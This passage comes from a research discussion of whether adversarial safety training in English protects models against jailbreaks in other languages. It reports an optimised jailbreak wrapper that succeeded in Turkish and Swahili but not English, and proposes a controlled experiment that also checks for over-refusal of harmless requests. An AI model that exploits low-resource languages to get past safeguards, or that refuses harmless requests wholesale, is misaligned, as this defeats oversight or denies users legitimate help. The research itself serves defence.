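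The indirect evidence is mixed. Models seem to use much the same refusal direction in many languages, so strengthening refusal in English could help in others. But Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the optimised wrapper completely in English but not in Turkish or Swahili, and MLJailDe caught few jailbreaks when Jiang and colleagues trained it only on English. Sonnet's training data is not public, and MLJailDe's base model was not multilingual, so neither case settles the question.

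For a direct test, researchers would train two copies of a model, one against an English-speaking attacker and the other with the same amount of ordinary safety training. They would then give attackers working in Swahili the same number of attempts against each copy. They would also need to compare how often each copy refuses harmless Swahili requests, since the first might resist more attacks only because it refuses more requests of every kind.
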